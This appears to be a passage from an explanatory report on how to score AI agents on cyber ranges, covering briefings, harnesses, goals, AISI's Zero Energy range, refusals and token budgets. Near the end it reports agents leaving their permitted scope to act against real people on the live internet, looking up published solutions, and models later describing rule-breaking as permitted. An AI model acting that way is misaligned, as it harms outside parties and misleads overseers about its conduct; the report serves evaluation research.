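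Progress can't be counted in steps without a reference path. AISI explained in December 2026 that its newest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents had one objective, to recover a stored form of the password for an administrator account. Scoring only that objective doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came when it failed. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, so they can be compared only on time and cost. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

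## Choosing what the agent is told and can see

After choosing how to record progress, a scorer has to decide how much the agent may know at the start. Each planning model behind the usual measures assumes a particular kind of attacker, and a language model doesn't quite match any of these attackers.

### Four observers of one network

Four hypothetical attackers each face the payroll firm's network. The first, a classical planner, starts with the network's layout and the configuration of every machine. Its data already includes the flaw in the contact form, the password in the backup script and the reused login, so it has no reason to scan anything and only has to put the actions in order.

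A POMDP planner like the one Sarraute and colleagues built is given the connections between machines, but only probabilities for what each machine runs, so it scans when the result is likely to improve its plan enough to justify the scan. It can still plan only for the configurations its designer listed. If none of them includes a password in a backup script, that possibility has a probability of zero, and no observation can raise it.

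The assumption that someone can list every possibility in advance does not hold for a human tester. She starts with a briefing and her experience of other firms, and she may think of the backup script because she has seen administrators make that mistake before. She can also phone the client to ask whether the file server is in scope, or whether a machine that has stopped responding has crashed, while the POMDP agent gets information only from scans and exploits. Her tools sometimes mislead her, whereas in Sarraute and colleagues' model a scan's result depends only on the machine's true configuration.

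A language-model agent interprets the output of its commands using what it learned in training. Like the tester, it doesn't need a list of possible configurations. A POMDP assumes that the attacker forgets nothing, since its belief sums up everything it has observed, but an agent can lose a password when the text containing it drops out of its memory. A POMDP also assumes that the modeller chooses the attacker's initial belief, but nobody chose the agent's.

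That initial belief may even include the solution. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 120 systems from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software. They disguised the systems so that agents couldn't recognise them and left out popular practice sites whose solutions are online. An agent that remembers a published solution knows nearly as much as the classical planner, even if its briefing contains only an address.

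### A belief that nobody wrote down

Sarraute and colleagues' planner stores its probabilities, so anyone can look up the values it held before an action and check whether the action was worth taking. A language model keeps no such record. Suppose an agent on the payroll network ignores the staff laptops and goes straight to the file server. It may have judged the server more likely to hold useful passwords, or it may have failed to take the laptops into account. The log would show the same commands in both cases, so a scorer couldn't tell a good decision from an oversight that happened to work out.

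A model's written reasoning before a command can help, although it may leave out the real reason for the choice. Another option is to ask the model for its estimates. In a pilot study for *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, GPT-4o used 50 logs from a practice Windows network to estimate how many steps remained to the goal. Its estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, on a type of network where a successful attack takes five to ten steps. It was much better at ranking, with a correlation of 0.71 between the estimated and actual order. Estimates like these might show which of two routes a model thought was shorter, but they are too rough for POMDP calculations. In the example with two exploits, the right decision depended on whether a probability was above or below 10%.

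*PentestJudge* (2025) examines whether a language model can grade an agent's conduct throughout a run against a rubric, instead of checking only the end state. Such a judge can mark down an action that nothing in the log supports. But it reads the same log as a human grader, so it is no better at telling what the agent had forgotten.

### How much a briefing changes the score

Liu and colleagues ran AgentCyberRange at three levels of information, each including the one before. The table shows what each level adds and how the best system, GPT-5.5 with Codex, scored.

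| | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| Level 1 | Which pages are vulnerable | A map of the internal subnetworks and machines |
| Level 2 | The type of flaw on each page | Named flaws and other hints, such as where to find a leaked password |
| Score without hints | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Score with more concrete hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

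On the web applications, hints raised GPT-5.5's average from about 18 of the 110 vulnerabilities to about 36. Most agents improved a lot, by up to 21.8 percentage points, when told which pages were vulnerable. Knowing the type of flaw helped less, and less consistently, so their main difficulty was evidently finding the right page.

In the company networks, a map alone barely helped several of the agents. Unlike the POMDP planner, an agent with a map has no list of exploits or probabilities, and it still has to work out which of about 20 machines matter and how to reach them. Naming the flaws helped more, and GPT-5.5 then took an average of 19 of the 41 scored machines instead of 13. These hints brought it much closer to a classical planner's knowledge, but it still missed more than half of the machines, so ignorance of the network explains only part of its failures.

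Evaluators therefore need to publish the briefing along with the score. If one evaluator gave GPT-5.5 the fullest hints and another gave Claude Opus 4.7 none, GPT-5.5 would score three times as high on the company networks (46.3% against 15.0%), although it scores only about twice as high when neither gets hints. The right briefing depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Level 0 is closest to NIST's outsider test, while the higher levels suit a firm that wants to know what an attacker could do with a leaked network diagram or a list of its unpatched software. The briefing also includes help that is easy to overlook, such as the attack tools and short instructions for using them that Liu and colleagues gave every agent. An agent without those might have scored lower at every level.

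### Coping with uncertainty by pattern-matching

Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, offer a reason why language models might manage without an explicit belief. They argue that much of a tester's work is matching what she sees to what she has seen before. More than 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 companies manage their accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory, so testers see the same mistakes repeatedly. A tester who finds one badly outdated setting may guess that the rest of the network is also ten years behind and choose her attacks accordingly. Language models are good at matching patterns and have been trained on many published walkthroughs of attacks.

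Happe and Cito extend this argument to uncertainty. A failed attack can lock an account or crash a server, and a rule-based planner's picture of the network then stays wrong until someone corrects it. A language model can disregard the parts of its notes that no longer fit. They present the whole explanation as speculation because there are few studies of how testers make decisions, and they base it partly on one author's 13 years as a tester.

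Their argument does suggest an answer to Hoffmann's question of where the initial belief should come from, which is that a language model learns it from accounts of other networks. In some runs, agents also picked out useful evidence. In one AgentCyberRange network, GPT-5.5 dismissed an unproductive server, recovered an administrator's login from a database and used it to break into a machine on the next subnetwork.

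Most of the reported failures happen afterwards, when an agent has to gather evidence and remember it. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, 18% of the 200 failed runs failed because the agent forgot something it had found earlier, such as a password. In a separate test in the same paper, a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when its context window (the text it can take in at once) was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. The same process may well lead an agent to disregard outdated notes and to lose notes that are still good.

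Agents also overlook evidence they have already been shown. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the failures of an agent system called VulnBot. When a flag appeared in the middle of a long output, the model left it out of its summary. On long tasks, the system sometimes confused its own machine with the target and searched for the flag there. In another case of pattern-matching, it tried to insert database commands wherever a web page accepted input, without first judging whether that could work.

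Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, had the opposite problem in tests by Wang, Shi and colleagues. It often failed to recognise a form of web address that an experienced tester would use to identify the program running the site. All of these failures involve models older than the strongest of late 2026. If GPT-6.2 Astra had lost passwords or missed clues this often, it would probably have had trouble solving AISI's Zero Energy range in every run.

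One much larger estimate of wasted effort needs a correction for hindsight. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) compared agents' logs with reference solutions on simulated networks. They found that 47% to 90% of the commands from the best agent using an ordinary terminal were irrelevant, depending on the model and the network. Some behaviour was plainly useless. For example, another system, PentestGPT, often tried to cover its tracks on its own attacking machine. But the study counted a task as relevant only if a successful attack required it, so the figure also includes reasonable attempts on servers that turned out to be secure.

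### Giving the agent a written state

Several research groups keep the record of the network in ordinary software instead of the model's memory. Incalmo, built by Singer and colleagues, keeps a database of the machines, services and passwords found so far. Its attack graph uses this database to list possible routes, so the graph changes as the attacker learns more. The language model plans with five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out.

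The researchers tested Incalmo on 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it obtained at least one critical file or machine on 37 of them. The same model with an ordinary terminal and a prompt written with an expert's help did so on three. The standard was lenient, because one success in five attempts was enough. Incalmo obtained every critical asset on only nine networks, even with its five attempts combined.

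The models improved mostly because they had a short menu of reliable actions, much like the one a simulator supplies, and less because the written state helped them remember. When Singer and colleagues hid the database and the attack graph from the planning model on ten of the networks, Incalmo succeeded on between one and five fewer, depending on the model. When they restored both but replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller ones, none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any network.

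The planning model also failed to collect information that was available to it. It sometimes stopped after obtaining one critical asset, although it could have queried the attack graph for further routes. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan from inside a network can reveal machines that a scan from outside cannot. In a POMDP, the designer would build this difference into the observation function.

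CheckMate, the system from Wang, Shi and colleagues, leaves more of the planning to a classical planner. Each action has preconditions and effects, as in an attack graph. When an action's effects can't be known in advance, as with a scan, a language model translates the output into facts. The planner then works out which actions have become possible, and the language model picks one and carries it out.

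CheckMate reached an interactive session on the target in 88% of its attempts on the 120 Vulhub systems. The researchers report a success rate more than 20% better than that of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, the strongest existing system they tested. On 20 tasks that both could complete, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. Over three runs of each task, CheckMate always succeeded, while Claude Code succeeded all three times on only 75% of the tasks. But each target was a single application, so these tests can't show whether the planner helps an attack spread through a network.

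Intentest, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, stores verified facts in a graph and allows a new step only if those facts support it. The researchers describe adding a fact as equivalent to updating a POMDP belief. They tested Intentest on web challenges from CTF competitions and ran every system on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reported percentages are consistent with 34 challenges, 12 of them hard.

| System | All challenges | Hard challenges |
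|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 88.2% (30 of 34) | 75.0% (9 of 12) |
| VulnBot | 44.1% (15 of 34) | 25.0% (3 of 12) |
| Claude Code | 41.2% (14 of 34) | 0% (0 of 12) |

The fact graph probably contributed to Intentest's lead, but nobody has measured how much. The researchers couldn't remove the graph because the rest of the system depends on it, and they acknowledge that VulnBot differs from Intentest in other ways. They did switch off a separate part that recommends the next step from records of past attacks. Without it, Intentest solved the same challenges but needed an average of 11 rounds for each instead of seven.

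A written state lets the scorer check, for example, whether an agent had recorded a password before it tried to log in. But these records are not full beliefs, because CheckMate's planner and Intentest both store facts without probabilities. Intentest's facts are also permanent, and CheckMate's published procedure only adds new ones, so neither record would show that an agent had lost access to a machine. PentestGPT v2, the system introduced in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, comes closer to a belief by giving evidence a confidence score, from 0.3 for speculation to 1.0 for a working exploit or a valid password. However, the designers assigned these scores by type of evidence rather than by how often such leads succeed.

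### Does the score belong to the model or the harness?

Incalmo raised Sonnet 4's result from three networks to 37 without any change to the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues tried to find out how much of the performance of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 came from the harness and how much from the model. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in another harness, OpenInterpreter, and separately ran OpenAI's o4-mini in Claude Code. Neither combination identified a specific exploitable weakness on any task. Either change alone removed most of the performance, so it makes no sense to credit a fixed share to the model and the rest to the harness.

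Other results suggest that the choice of harness matters less as models improve. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* compared five harnesses on 104 web tasks. The harnesses solved 27% to 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so even the weakest harness with GPT-5 beat the strongest with GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that many older designs made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

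However, the difference between the best and worst harness narrowed only from 12 percentage points to nine, and the same researchers then widened it again with PentestGPT v2. With Claude Opus 4.5 in its extended reasoning mode, PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the tasks, while four older harnesses solved between 51% and 60%. But PentestGPT v2 also failed when Liu and colleagues tried it on AgentCyberRange cases that none of their other systems had solved without hints.

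Newer models can also manage without help that earlier ones needed. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, which covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported that Claude still struggled to explore and exploit a network, "at least without a little help". Summarizing Anthropic's later tests, Mark0 writes in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* that Sonnet 4.5 could carry out multistage attacks using only standard tools. An evaluator who never updates the harness may therefore give a new model help that it doesn't need, or hold it back with restrictions designed for an older one.

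There is good reason to compare models in a single harness, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues did with DeepRed, because differences in the scores then come from the models. Even so, a shared harness can suit one model better than another. When harnesses are being compared, the model should stay fixed, as in the Intentest study. This can also be unfair. Claude Code had to run on DeepSeek V4 Pro in that study, and it might have done better with one of Anthropic's own models.

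The best available combination of model and harness is more informative for assessing danger, because an attacker can choose any harness. Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo's code, so a report that Sonnet 4 succeeded on three networks out of 40 would have badly understated what an attacker could do with the model. Liu and colleagues came close to this approach by pairing each model with its developer's own harness where one existed. Their results rank these combinations, so some of GPT-5.5's lead may be due to Codex.

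Evaluators who report a score obtained with a powerful harness should also state which work the harness did. Incalmo's result on 37 networks shows that Sonnet 4 could choose well among five tasks, but not that it could carry them out, because conventional programs did that. When the researchers had Sonnet 3.5 both plan the attack and carry out all five tasks, it failed on all three networks they tried.

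Testing every combination would show more, but Singer and colleagues estimated that running nine systems with ten models five times on each of the 40 networks could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. They ran only some of these combinations. On the ten networks where they varied the model, the harness made more difference than the model. Incalmo succeeded on six to nine of those networks with every model they tried, including small ones, while larger models with an ordinary terminal succeeded on only two.

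## Deciding the goal and crediting routes nobody planned

A briefing also gives the agent a goal, and a score is fair only if it measures that goal. The usual measures were designed for testers and planners whose goals often differ from the one in an agent's prompt.

### Three goals on the payroll network

The payroll firm gave its tester a target, but it hired her because it wanted to learn about its weaknesses. Such firms usually want a tester to find as many weaknesses as she can, stay within the agreed systems, and write a report that staff can act on. Suppose the network has 13 weaknesses, and she found and reported three. A second, more thorough tester finds 11 but never reaches the payroll database.

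A planner maximises whatever reward its designer sets. Suppose reading the payroll records adds 100 to the reward and each action subtracts 1. Suppose also that the first tester used 60 actions and the second used 200.

| | Direct tester | Thorough tester |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found, out of 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Read the payroll records | Yes | No |
| Total reward | 40 | −200 |

The thorough tester did more for a firm that wants to repair its network, but she comes last on two of the three measures. If the designer also added 40 for each weakness found, she would come first, with a total of 240 to the other tester's 160.

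A language-model agent pursues the goal in its prompt, so the same agent can have a different goal on each range. On AgentCyberRange's web applications, Liu and colleagues tell the agent to find as many vulnerabilities as possible, so the number it finds is a fair measure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give their attacking agent an entry point and a set of objectives. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the only objective was to obtain the stored form of one administrator's password. An agent with a single target has no reason to look for a second way in, so the number of weaknesses it found would be a poor measure of its performance.

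Most of these scores leave out the report that a human tester would write. Liu and colleagues divide a penetration test into four stages (reconnaissance, web exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting), but AgentCyberRange concentrates on the middle two. An agent has to supply a working script for each web vulnerability, but its score doesn't drop if it can't explain how serious the flaw is or how to fix it. A firm choosing an AI tester would want to know whether it can explain both.

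Scope is also set differently for each of the three. The human tester knows from her contract what she may attack. A planner cannot leave the permitted network because its list of actions includes only targets inside that network. An agent with a terminal can type any command, so the evaluator has to state the limits in the prompt, enforce them in the network, or preferably both.

### When an agent takes another route

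Even with a single agreed target, a reference path rewards one way of reaching it. In the toy network described earlier, one route runs from the start through machines A and B to the goal, D, and the other runs through C. Suppose the designers planned only the first route, so the scored steps are A, B and D. Agent X took over A and B, agent Y took over C and D, and agent Z took over only C.

| | Agent X (A, B) | Agent Y (C, D) | Agent Z (C) |
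|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only for listed machines taken | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Reaching D also earns the steps before it | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Hops left to D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first rule ranks X above Y, although only Y reached the goal. That rule can still be right if the designers chose A and B to test particular skills, because Y has not shown those skills and a score of 3 of 3 would credit it with attacks it never made. The second rule suits an evaluator who wants to know how close an agent came to the goal. Reporting the furthest step reached, as CAISI did for Kimi K3, has much the same effect.

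Z scores zero under both rules because it has not reached any point on the planned path, even though it is one hop from the goal, like X. This scoring also distorts averages. Suppose one agent always goes through C and gets from there to D in half its runs, while another always stops at B. Under the second rule, the first agent averages 1.5 steps and the second averages 2, so the agent that never finishes ranks higher.

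Scoring by the distance left to D gives X and Z the same score, at least if distance is counted in hops. But a grader can measure that distance only on a graph that includes C, and designers who overlooked the route through C when they planned the path may also have left C off the graph.

An unplanned route can also come from a fault in the range. Y may have reached D through the simulated company's own machines, as an attacker would, or by tampering with the software that runs the range, which exploits a weakness no real company has. A score based only on whether the agent reached D would be the same for both runs, so someone has to read the log to tell them apart.

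### Real flaws that are not on the list

The same difficulty arises when the goal is to find as many vulnerabilities as possible. AgentCyberRange's main score gives no credit for real flaws missing from its list, and agents did find some. One was a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw) in the image-generation program ComfyUI that let attackers write files wherever they chose.

Liu and colleagues use a list of flaws so that a program can check the results automatically. For a listed flaw, the program already has the web address and the expected effect of a successful attack. For an unlisted one, a person would have to confirm that it is real and that the agent has not reported the same flaw twice under different names. With six systems attacking 15 applications three times each, someone would have to read the reports from 270 runs at the lowest level of help alone. The list also makes it possible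 to calculate the percentage of flaws found. Without it, the findings could only be counted, because nobody knows how many flaws a real application contains.

Liu and colleagues also tried to keep the list fair to an outside attacker by leaving out flaws that an agent could exploit only if it knew details hidden in the source code, such as the private names of parts of the program. Any listed flaw that an agent misses is therefore one it could have found.

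The rule puts agents that find unusual flaws at a disadvantage. Suppose an application has eight listed flaws. One agent finds three of them, and another finds two of them and two unlisted ones. The first scores 38% and the second 25%, although the second found more real flaws and did more of what the prompt asked. The second agent may also have had less time to look for listed flaws because it was working on the unlisted ones.

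Those uncredited flaws may be the best evidence of an agent's ability, because nobody had found them before and they could not have been described in its training data. About half of the listed vulnerabilities were already public, so the training data could have included them. Liu and colleagues mention the unlisted findings separately from the score, which seems a reasonable compromise, but a reader who compares only the percentages will miss them.

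### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI built a range, Zero Energy, with no intended attack. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time.

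Models solved it the first time AISI used it. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help, by routes that AISI had not deliberately put there. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs.

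AISI also reported that the two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. These details must have come from the logs, because the score records only that the models reached the objective.

A planted route would have made this kind of work harder to detect. One of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical", the highest cyber risk rating in its safety framework, is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. On a range with a reference path, the designers have already devised an attack, and the agent may only have to rediscover it. AISI says the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating.

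Several conditions limit what the results mean:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work. The results therefore describe what the model can do, and a member of the public would probably get much less help from it.
- The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding. The test doesn't show whether the models could have escaped detection, kept their access or done damage on a live network.
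- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI says that in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in.

The setup error is the most important detail for a scorer. An outside attacker has to break in and then spread, and the error let the models skip at least part of breaking in. In NIST's terms, AISI meant to run something like an outsider test but ran something closer to an insider test. The error is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from an existing foothold.

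### Reading a failure when nobody knows the solution

The designers of a range with a planned path know that at least one attack works. Nobody knew whether any attack would work on Zero Energy until a model got in. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's failures could have meant either that it was too weak or that the network had no way in. The Astra runs showed that one existed, so we can now read Sol's result as a failure to find or use it. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

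This applies only to the starting position the models had. No published run shows that an attacker can break into Zero Energy from outside. If a model fails to do so in the next version, it will again be unclear whether the task is possible until another model or a person succeeds. NASimJax avoided this problem by repairing every simulated network until it had a solution, which it could do only because it listed every possible attack.

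The missing path also makes partial progress harder to record. Thesis9 and Constantin report each Zero Energy run only as solved or failed, so their results don't show how far Sol got.

Evaluators can score an agent without planning its route by counting the machines it takes over. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this on CYBER RANGES, a commercial platform for military and company exercises, in scenarios that have no flags. They counted the machines on which their attacking agent gained full administrator control. In one scenario, a simulated company with 13 machines, the agent took over 11 when there was no defender. Adding an AI defender cut that number by 45%, to about six, a drop that a pass/fail score could have hidden.

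The count has weaknesses too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their agent gained full control of the Windows domain in every undefended scenario, so the two machines it never took in the company scenario may not have mattered to the goal. The same defender also slowed the attack by a factor of three, which the count doesn't measure. On a range like Zero Energy, an agent might spend hours developing a new technique, and its count would stay at zero until the technique worked.

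Graphs drawn from logs, like those in *Cybersecurity AI*, don't need a planned route either. Someone could draw the routes that the Astra models found and look for parts of them in Sol's failed runs. But this would only measure how closely Sol's runs matched those routes, and Sol might have been on a different route that would also have worked.

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could do at least this much in this environment and AISI thinks they can probably do more. It says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much. The difference can't be calculated from the scores, since one is 22 of 32 steps on a network and the other is a recovered password on a different network. There is no comparison yet with other companies' models, which AISI intends to test on the range later.

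### Refusals

An evaluator must decide how to treat some runs before including them in an average. Suppose an agent attempts the same target ten times. It reaches the target as intended in three runs and by finding a published solution in one. Two runs end when the model refuses to continue, and the other four fail.

| Treatment of the runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count every run as it ended | 4 of 10 (40%) |
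| Count the looked-up answer as a failure | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Leave out the refusals | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Leave out the refusals and the looked-up answer | 3 of 7 (43%) |

All four rates come from the same logs, and an evaluator could defend any of them for some purpose, so the reader needs to know how many runs of each kind there were as well as the final rate.

Leaving out refusals, as Liu and colleagues did for Claude Opus 4.7, works well if the model refuses about equally often on easy and hard tasks. Suppose that, without refusals, a model would succeed in four of five attempts on an easy network and one of five on a hard one, or 50% overall. If it refuses four of the attempts on the hard network and fails the other, leaving out the refusals overstates its ability at 67% (4 of 6), while counting them as failures understates it at 40% (4 of 10). Publishing the number of refusals for each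 network would let readers see the problem.

Testing with safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy, should remove most refusals. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because it requires the developer's cooperation. A table that mixes models tested with and without safeguards would partly compare how often the models refuse.

### Looked-up answers

An agent can capture a flag by reading a published solution instead of working out the attack, and a check that looks only for the flag gives that run full credit. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that agents retrieved such write-ups in their experiments, and they list this among the emergent behaviours relevant to benchmark integrity.

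Looking things up can be legitimate, since human testers search for known flaws all the time and forbidding it makes the test less realistic. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention two agent systems, CRAKEN and HackSynth, that use write-ups by design. The useful distinction is probably between general knowledge, such as how a flaw works, and the solution to the network under test. A real attacker can often look up how a flaw works but would rarely find a published guide to the victim's network.

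Ranges differ in how easily an agent could find existing solutions to them. Part of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' evidence comes from commercial practice networks that many other people have attacked. Their CYBER RANGES scenarios were not public, so their agent is much less likely to have found solutions to them, and it took control of every one when no defender was present. On Zero Energy, the models had no solution to look up, because AISI had never used the range before and had planted no solution, and the models had no internet access.

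An agent's own account of how it succeeded is less reliable evidence than the log of its commands. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had examined for this behaviour tried at least once to go outside the limits of a task or break a stated rule to reach a goal. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had done anything wrong, their answers acknowledged it in fewer than half of the cases and often described the actions as permitted.

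### Actions outside the permitted network

A run can also be misleading because the agent left the area it was supposed to attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this scope expansion and list it alongside retrieving write-ups. In July 2026, AISI stopped a test in which, according to its August *Incident Report*, agents working on a cyber range took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Its investigation found no evidence that these actions had caused real harm.

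AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one, and found 19 such actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 must have accounted for the other nine runs. That is about 21% of its 43 runs, compared with 3% of Sol's 35. Counting runs is fairer than counting actions here, because many of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

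The goal AISI set was part of the cause. The agents were trying to solve the range, and AISI had not specifically told them to avoid this kind of conduct. In some runs, an error in the prompt also misled the agent into believing that no solution existed within the permitted scope. A failure in one of those runs is weak evidence about the model's ability, because the agent was working on a different and apparently impossible task. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found that in some runs the agent went out of scope even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

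A score that checks only whether the agent reached the final target doesn't measure whether it stayed in scope. An agent that goes out of scope and fails gets the same zero as one that stays in scope and fails. If going out of scope helps it reach the target, it gets full marks. A firm that wants an AI tester should disqualify the agent for either out-of-scope run, just as it would end the contract of a human tester who attacked strangers, however much she found. For a government that wants to know what a malicious user could do, the run may be evidence of capability, since criminals do not respect scope. But it is evidence about something other than the range, so it doesn't belong in the range's success rate.

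The incident also made it harder for AISI to treat its runs as separate trials, because some agents found and used material that agents in other runs had left behind. If one run makes a later one easier, ten successes are weaker evidence than ten from runs that each started fresh, and the order of the runs can affect how the models compare.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 it had tightened its internet access controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, and it was able to resume most testing. It had also promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. A range like Zero Energy can't pass that check because it has no intended route.

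Cutting off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, keeps an agent from reaching outside targets and published answers. It also removes tools and public information that a real attacker would have, which is why AISI had allowed access in the earlier test. A model that fails on a closed range might have succeeded with a search engine, so two scores are comparable only if the agents had the same internet access.

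## Setting the budget and reading repeated runs

Finally, the scorer chooses how much effort to allow in each run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, lists actions, tokens, time and money as four common limits. Evaluators set limits to keep tests affordable, and for a long time raising them rarely changed the results. AISI and Irregular found that this changed around November 2025, when new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

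### Four units of effort

A planner knows the cost of an action before taking it. Speicher and colleagues give each exploit a cost c(a), which can stand for time or money and is 1 by default. In their worked example the attacker has a budget of 3, so she can try three exploits. Unlike this attacker, an AI agent also uses some of its budget to work out which exploit to use and to type the command.

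The nearest equivalent for an agent is a count of its actions, but one action can do much more work than another. Suppose one agent checks 254 network addresses one at a time, and another writes a short script that checks them all. The first uses 254 actions and the second uses one, although they send the same traffic. Liu and colleagues allow 500 actions on each AgentCyberRange network and 150 on each web application, so the first agent would use about half its network budget on this check.

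| Unit | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | How many commands the agent issues | How much work it packs into one command |
| Tokens | How much text the model reads and writes, including its reasoning | How often it rereads earlier text |
| Hours | How long the attack takes, including slow scans | How fast the model's servers are |
| Money | What an attacker would pay for the model | Changes in the developer's prices |

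Token counts include the thinking that action counts miss, but they also include a lot of earlier text that the model rereads before each new command. GPT-5.5 averaged about 37 million tokens per network in at most 500 actions, or at least about 75,000 tokens per action. Most of those tokens were probably reread text.

AgentCyberRange also has a two-hour limit, which seems to have affected some systems more than others. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per network, so at least seven in ten of its runs must have lasted more than 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes and used twice as many tokens. Time was probably the tighter limit for GLM-5.1, so the same model might have scored higher on faster servers.

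A budget limit can be converted from one unit to another only roughly, because the conversion depends on the model and the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared published limits on two software benchmarks by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached each limit. A limit of 250 actions on one benchmark came to about 16 million tokens, and a limit of 3.3 hours on the other came to about 7.3 million.

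### Why AISI plots steps against tokens

A low score at a single budget could mean that the agent couldn't do the task or that it ran out of budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set a budget of 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that can finish with a larger one. AISI plots scored steps against tokens, so a reader can see whether a model was still making progress when the run ended.

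In its March work on shorter tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. To illustrate what this could mean for a risk assessment, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles between four and five times over that range, and each doubling adds about five percentage points but takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

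A curve that has levelled off is more informative than one that is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, at the end of the test, it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, two of five models had levelled off on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the later version of Mythos Preview at a high one. More tokens alone would probably not have helped either model much, though a different harness might have. The earlier Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at the same budget.

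The number of runs averaged can also change along a curve. For three older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If those five happened to be better than the rest, the average would jump at 10 million tokens without any run having improved. AISI marks this point with a dashed line.

### Success within a budget

A success rate over repeated runs matches the second of Hoffmann's planning objectives, the chance of reaching the goal within a budget. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from a set of runs. For run i, let κᵢ be the number of tokens used when the agent first succeeds. With N runs, the success rate at budget t is

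S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

Runs that never succeed count in N but not in the numerator. One set of long runs therefore also gives a success rate for every smaller budget.

The rates for smaller budgets can be too low, because an attacker who knows she has a smaller budget may choose differently. In the earlier example with two exploits, an attacker with a budget of 50 who starts with the exploit that uses less of it has a 50% chance of having succeeded by the time she has used 40. If she had known from the start that her budget was only 40, she could have used the other exploit and succeeded 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues tell agents on the networks that they have 500 actions and should use as many as possible, so the agents' progress after 150 actions is not a reliable guide to what they would do with a limit of 150.

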